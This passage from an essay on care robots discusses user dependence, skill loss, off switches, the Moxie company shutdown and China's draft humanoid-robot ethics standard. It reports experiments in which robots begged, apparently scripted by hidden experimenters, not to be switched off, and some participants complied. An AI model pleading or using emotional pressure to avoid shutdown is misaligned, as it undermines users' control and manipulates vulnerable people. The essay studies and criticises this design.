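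The relief may be incomplete. Some family carers of people with dementia wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. A user might then get the same nagging from the robot that she used to get from her daughter, because her daughter set it up.

Still, the reply seems right that dependence is not harmful in itself. People depend on glasses, wheelchairs and the water supply without being worse off. Dependence becomes dangerous when what they depend on is unreliable, or when someone can exploit their need for it.

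A user is safest if she can get help from both a robot and a person. If a carer is rough with her, she can send the carer away and the robot will still make lunch. She can also switch off the robot, because the carer will come tomorrow. A robot that adds to the help she already has makes both choices easier. But if her family stops visiting because she has a robot, she may end up as dependent as before, on the robot instead of her family.

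### Skills that fade

A robot that does everything for its user may also erode her abilities, a risk that Bedaf and colleagues acknowledged but didn't measure.

If a user comes to depend on the robot, the off switch loses value so slowly that she may not notice. Suppose a day without the robot would do her 2 points of harm in January but 9 in December, because she has got out of the habit of standing up. If a fault did her 5 points of harm a day, she would switch the robot off in January but not in December.

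An off switch can help a care robot's user keep her skills if she uses it before she has lost them. She might leave the robot off at breakfast twice a week, with somebody there the first few times in case she falls. This would give her some practice and show her what she can still do, which an emergency stop she never needs to press would not.

A rule that the robot offer the least assistance needed to get the task done could also help. Wilson's Assist software works much like this. But the user should have to agree to the rule, because keeping a skill isn't always worth the effort. A woman with little energy may prefer to let the robot butter her toast and spend her strength on painting. If she will lose the skill to her illness whatever she does, practice may only tire her.

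### Switching off a robot that objects

A user who has grown attached to the robot may be physically able to manage without it but unwilling to switch it off, because she enjoys its company or feels sorry for it. Two laboratory experiments have tested how strong this reluctance can be, though neither involved people who needed the robot.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), 49 people each teamed up with an iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a mobile face, to play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which made either clever or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. The instructions said that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever.

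When the experimenter told each participant to switch the robot off, it began to beg. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial. Participants were free to leave it on, but all 38 with usable results turned it off. They took 34.5 seconds on average with the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds with the pushy one that played badly, even though they had enjoyed playing with the clever one less.

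Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with these results because each version of the robot had only 8 or 11 participants. The experiment also can't show whether begging made a difference, since every robot begged.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested that directly. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot. It helped them plan a week and asked questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some it joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept to the task. Again, an experimenter secretly controlled it. Afterwards a voice on a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

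For about half of the participants, the robot then cried out that it was scared and asked them not to switch it off. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on. Of the 42 whose robot stayed silent, one did. Those who did try to switch it off waited for these average times:

| Robot's earlier manner | It objected | It stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty and personal | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
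| Kept to the task | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to take longest to switch off the chatty robot. They suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional outburst confused people. The chatty manner did not significantly affect whether people switched the robot off. However, people found the chatty robot more likeable, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards. A friendly design may therefore make switching a robot off more unpleasant even if it never objects.

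Some people who left the robot on weren't attached to it. ZME Science reports that six people didn't want to act against its will. Others felt sorry for it, wanted to see what it would do next or were afraid of pressing the wrong thing.

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, but the result fits Briggs and Scheutz's finding that a protesting Nao could talk people out of knocking down its tower. A person's instructions may have more influence than a robot's protests. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them felt uncomfortable but went up to the maximum when an experimenter urged them on. A user alone with her robot has nobody to urge her to switch it off.

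It is hard to say how much stronger the effect would be at home. A user who has talked to her robot every day for three years has had far longer to grow fond of it than a student who spent ten minutes with one. But she might also have a particular reason to switch it off, such as a wrist it has bruised, which the students did not.

### May a robot ask to stay on?

The Nao's plea contained no information about what would happen to people if they switched it off. A care robot may have such information. If it is holding its user above the bed, or is the only device that can call for help, it should tell her before she switches it off.

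A designer could therefore allow the robot to warn about the user's safety but forbid it to plead on its own behalf. It could say "If you turn me off, I can't ring anyone if you fall," but not "Please don't, I'm scared." The robot isn't scared, and the plea would be just as likely to persuade the user to leave it on when it was hurting her.

True warnings can also be manipulative. It would be cruel for a robot to remind a lonely woman every evening that she might die on the floor without it, even though this is true. The robot should give its warning once, in a neutral voice, and only about a danger the user is likely to face while it is off. It should then do as she asks, lowering her first if necessary. The manufacturer should have to publish the wording so that outsiders can check it for emotional pressure.

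A separate fall sensor that kept working when the robot was off would protect a woman with dementia without deceiving her. Somebody might defend having the robot plead to stay on, because she might leave it on if it sounded sad, even if she couldn't follow an explanation about fall alarms. But users like her would also be the least able to recognise the trick.

Designers can also make switching a robot off less upsetting. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, Bartneck says people hesitate especially if the robot would lose its memory or personality. A robot could save both when it shuts down and, if it does, tell its user so.

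### When the company switches everyone off

Many robots also depend on their manufacturer's servers. If those servers stop, the user can't use her own switch to get the robot working again.

Moxie was a small robot that talked with children and cost $799. Its maker, Embodied, designed it particularly for children with special social and emotional needs, and some of its users were autistic. In early December 2024 the company announced that it was closing and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. According to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, a prospective backer had withdrawn at short notice.

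Parents had to explain this to their children. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* quotes a father who wrote that to a child it felt like a death in the family. The robot wouldn't even have a standby mode with a few basic functions.

Moxie's safeguards depended on the servers too. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes KidFilter, cloud software that checked whether each conversation was suitable for children. Anyone who wanted to keep the robot talking safely would have to replace the filter as well as the language model.

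Embodied did try to keep the robots running. In a letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, it announced software that families could host at home in place of the company's servers. They first had to install the robot's latest update before those servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. This favoured families who heard in time and could follow technical instructions.

In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's announcements and users' online posts. They conclude that the closure left parents to handle the emotional and technical consequences and work out how to explain it to their children. They recommend that companies plan a robot's last weeks as carefully as its first, to help users detach from it. This would help a child say goodbye to a companion, but a man who relies on a robotic feeding arm would need a replacement before it stopped working.

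Moxie was not the first such failure. When it launched, Ackerman's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that several companies that made social robots for the home had already closed because of poor sales and reviews.

A built-in ethical rule can't keep a robot working if its manufacturer stops paying for the server it depends on. Manufacturers could reduce that dependence by making the basic safety functions work without the server. They could also leave the software and enough money for a few months' service with an independent body, since a bankrupt company can't be relied on to keep its promises. Large buyers are well placed to insist on these measures. Washington's Medicaid programme, for example, could make them a condition of paying for ElliQ.

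Keeping an abandoned robot running also has risks. A talking toy with old software may say something unsuitable, while a lifting robot that no longer gets security updates could injure someone. For a lifting robot, it may be better to guarantee a few months of full service, long enough to find a replacement, than to let volunteers maintain it indefinitely.

### China's draft standard

In December 2026 China proposed to regulate attachment with both a rule and a switch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots on 2 December, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists the main provisions:

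- The robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on.
- It must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent, and designers must limit "excessive" emotional companionship.
- The user must actively agree before any intimate physical contact.
- A single control must turn off the robot's emotional mode.
- Each robot must have a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

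The standard would also cover consent to data collection, automatic protection in private settings, and the permanent destruction of data when an owner scraps the robot. Stan (2026) writes in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the identifier is meant to let investigators trace an ethical incident to whoever is responsible. This is similar to the register proposed in the British principles of robotics.

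The emotional switch lets a user turn off the robot's flattery while keeping its fall alarm and the use of its arms. With a single off switch, she would have to give up her safety to get rid of the flattery. But a user who has become attached may not want to press the emotional switch, for much the same reason that the students left the Nao on. The ban on encouraging dependence is therefore more important, because it could protect her before she becomes attached. It should also stop the robot from pleading with her when she reaches for the switch.

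The constant reminders will probably achieve less. The students already knew that the Nao was a robot, and an experimenter had shown them its power button. A user with dementia may forget the reminder within minutes, and hearing it all day could confuse or upset them.

The ban will also be hard to enforce until somebody defines "excessive". A widow who talks to her robot for four hours a day may be withdrawing from her friends, or her friends may have died. A robot could look for signs of dependence only by monitoring her feelings. Similarly, an earlier Chinese draft on human-like AI would have required providers to recognise signs of distress or addiction and intervene, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

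Some of the companies helping to draft the standard have an interest in a loose definition. Stan names UBTech, Unitree and Agibot. UBTech sells humanoids for what it calls "emotional companionship" and had received more than 13,000 advance orders by July, as China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports. It makes sense to consult manufacturers because they know what they can build, but people who live with such robots and their carers should have as much say, and a week is a short time for them to comment.

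The Ministry of Science and Technology had issued broader guidelines on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under these guidelines, people must be able to suspend, adjust or stop a robot when necessary. Under them, developers of robots for children, elderly people and people with disabilities should also prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

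The term "over-reliance" is hard to apply to a man who can't lift a fork and depends completely on a robot to feed him. Making the robot less helpful wouldn't make him less disabled, but developers could reduce his risk by making sure he has another way to eat. Neither the guidelines nor the draft standard, as Xinhua describes them, would require that or keep his robot working if its manufacturer went bankrupt.
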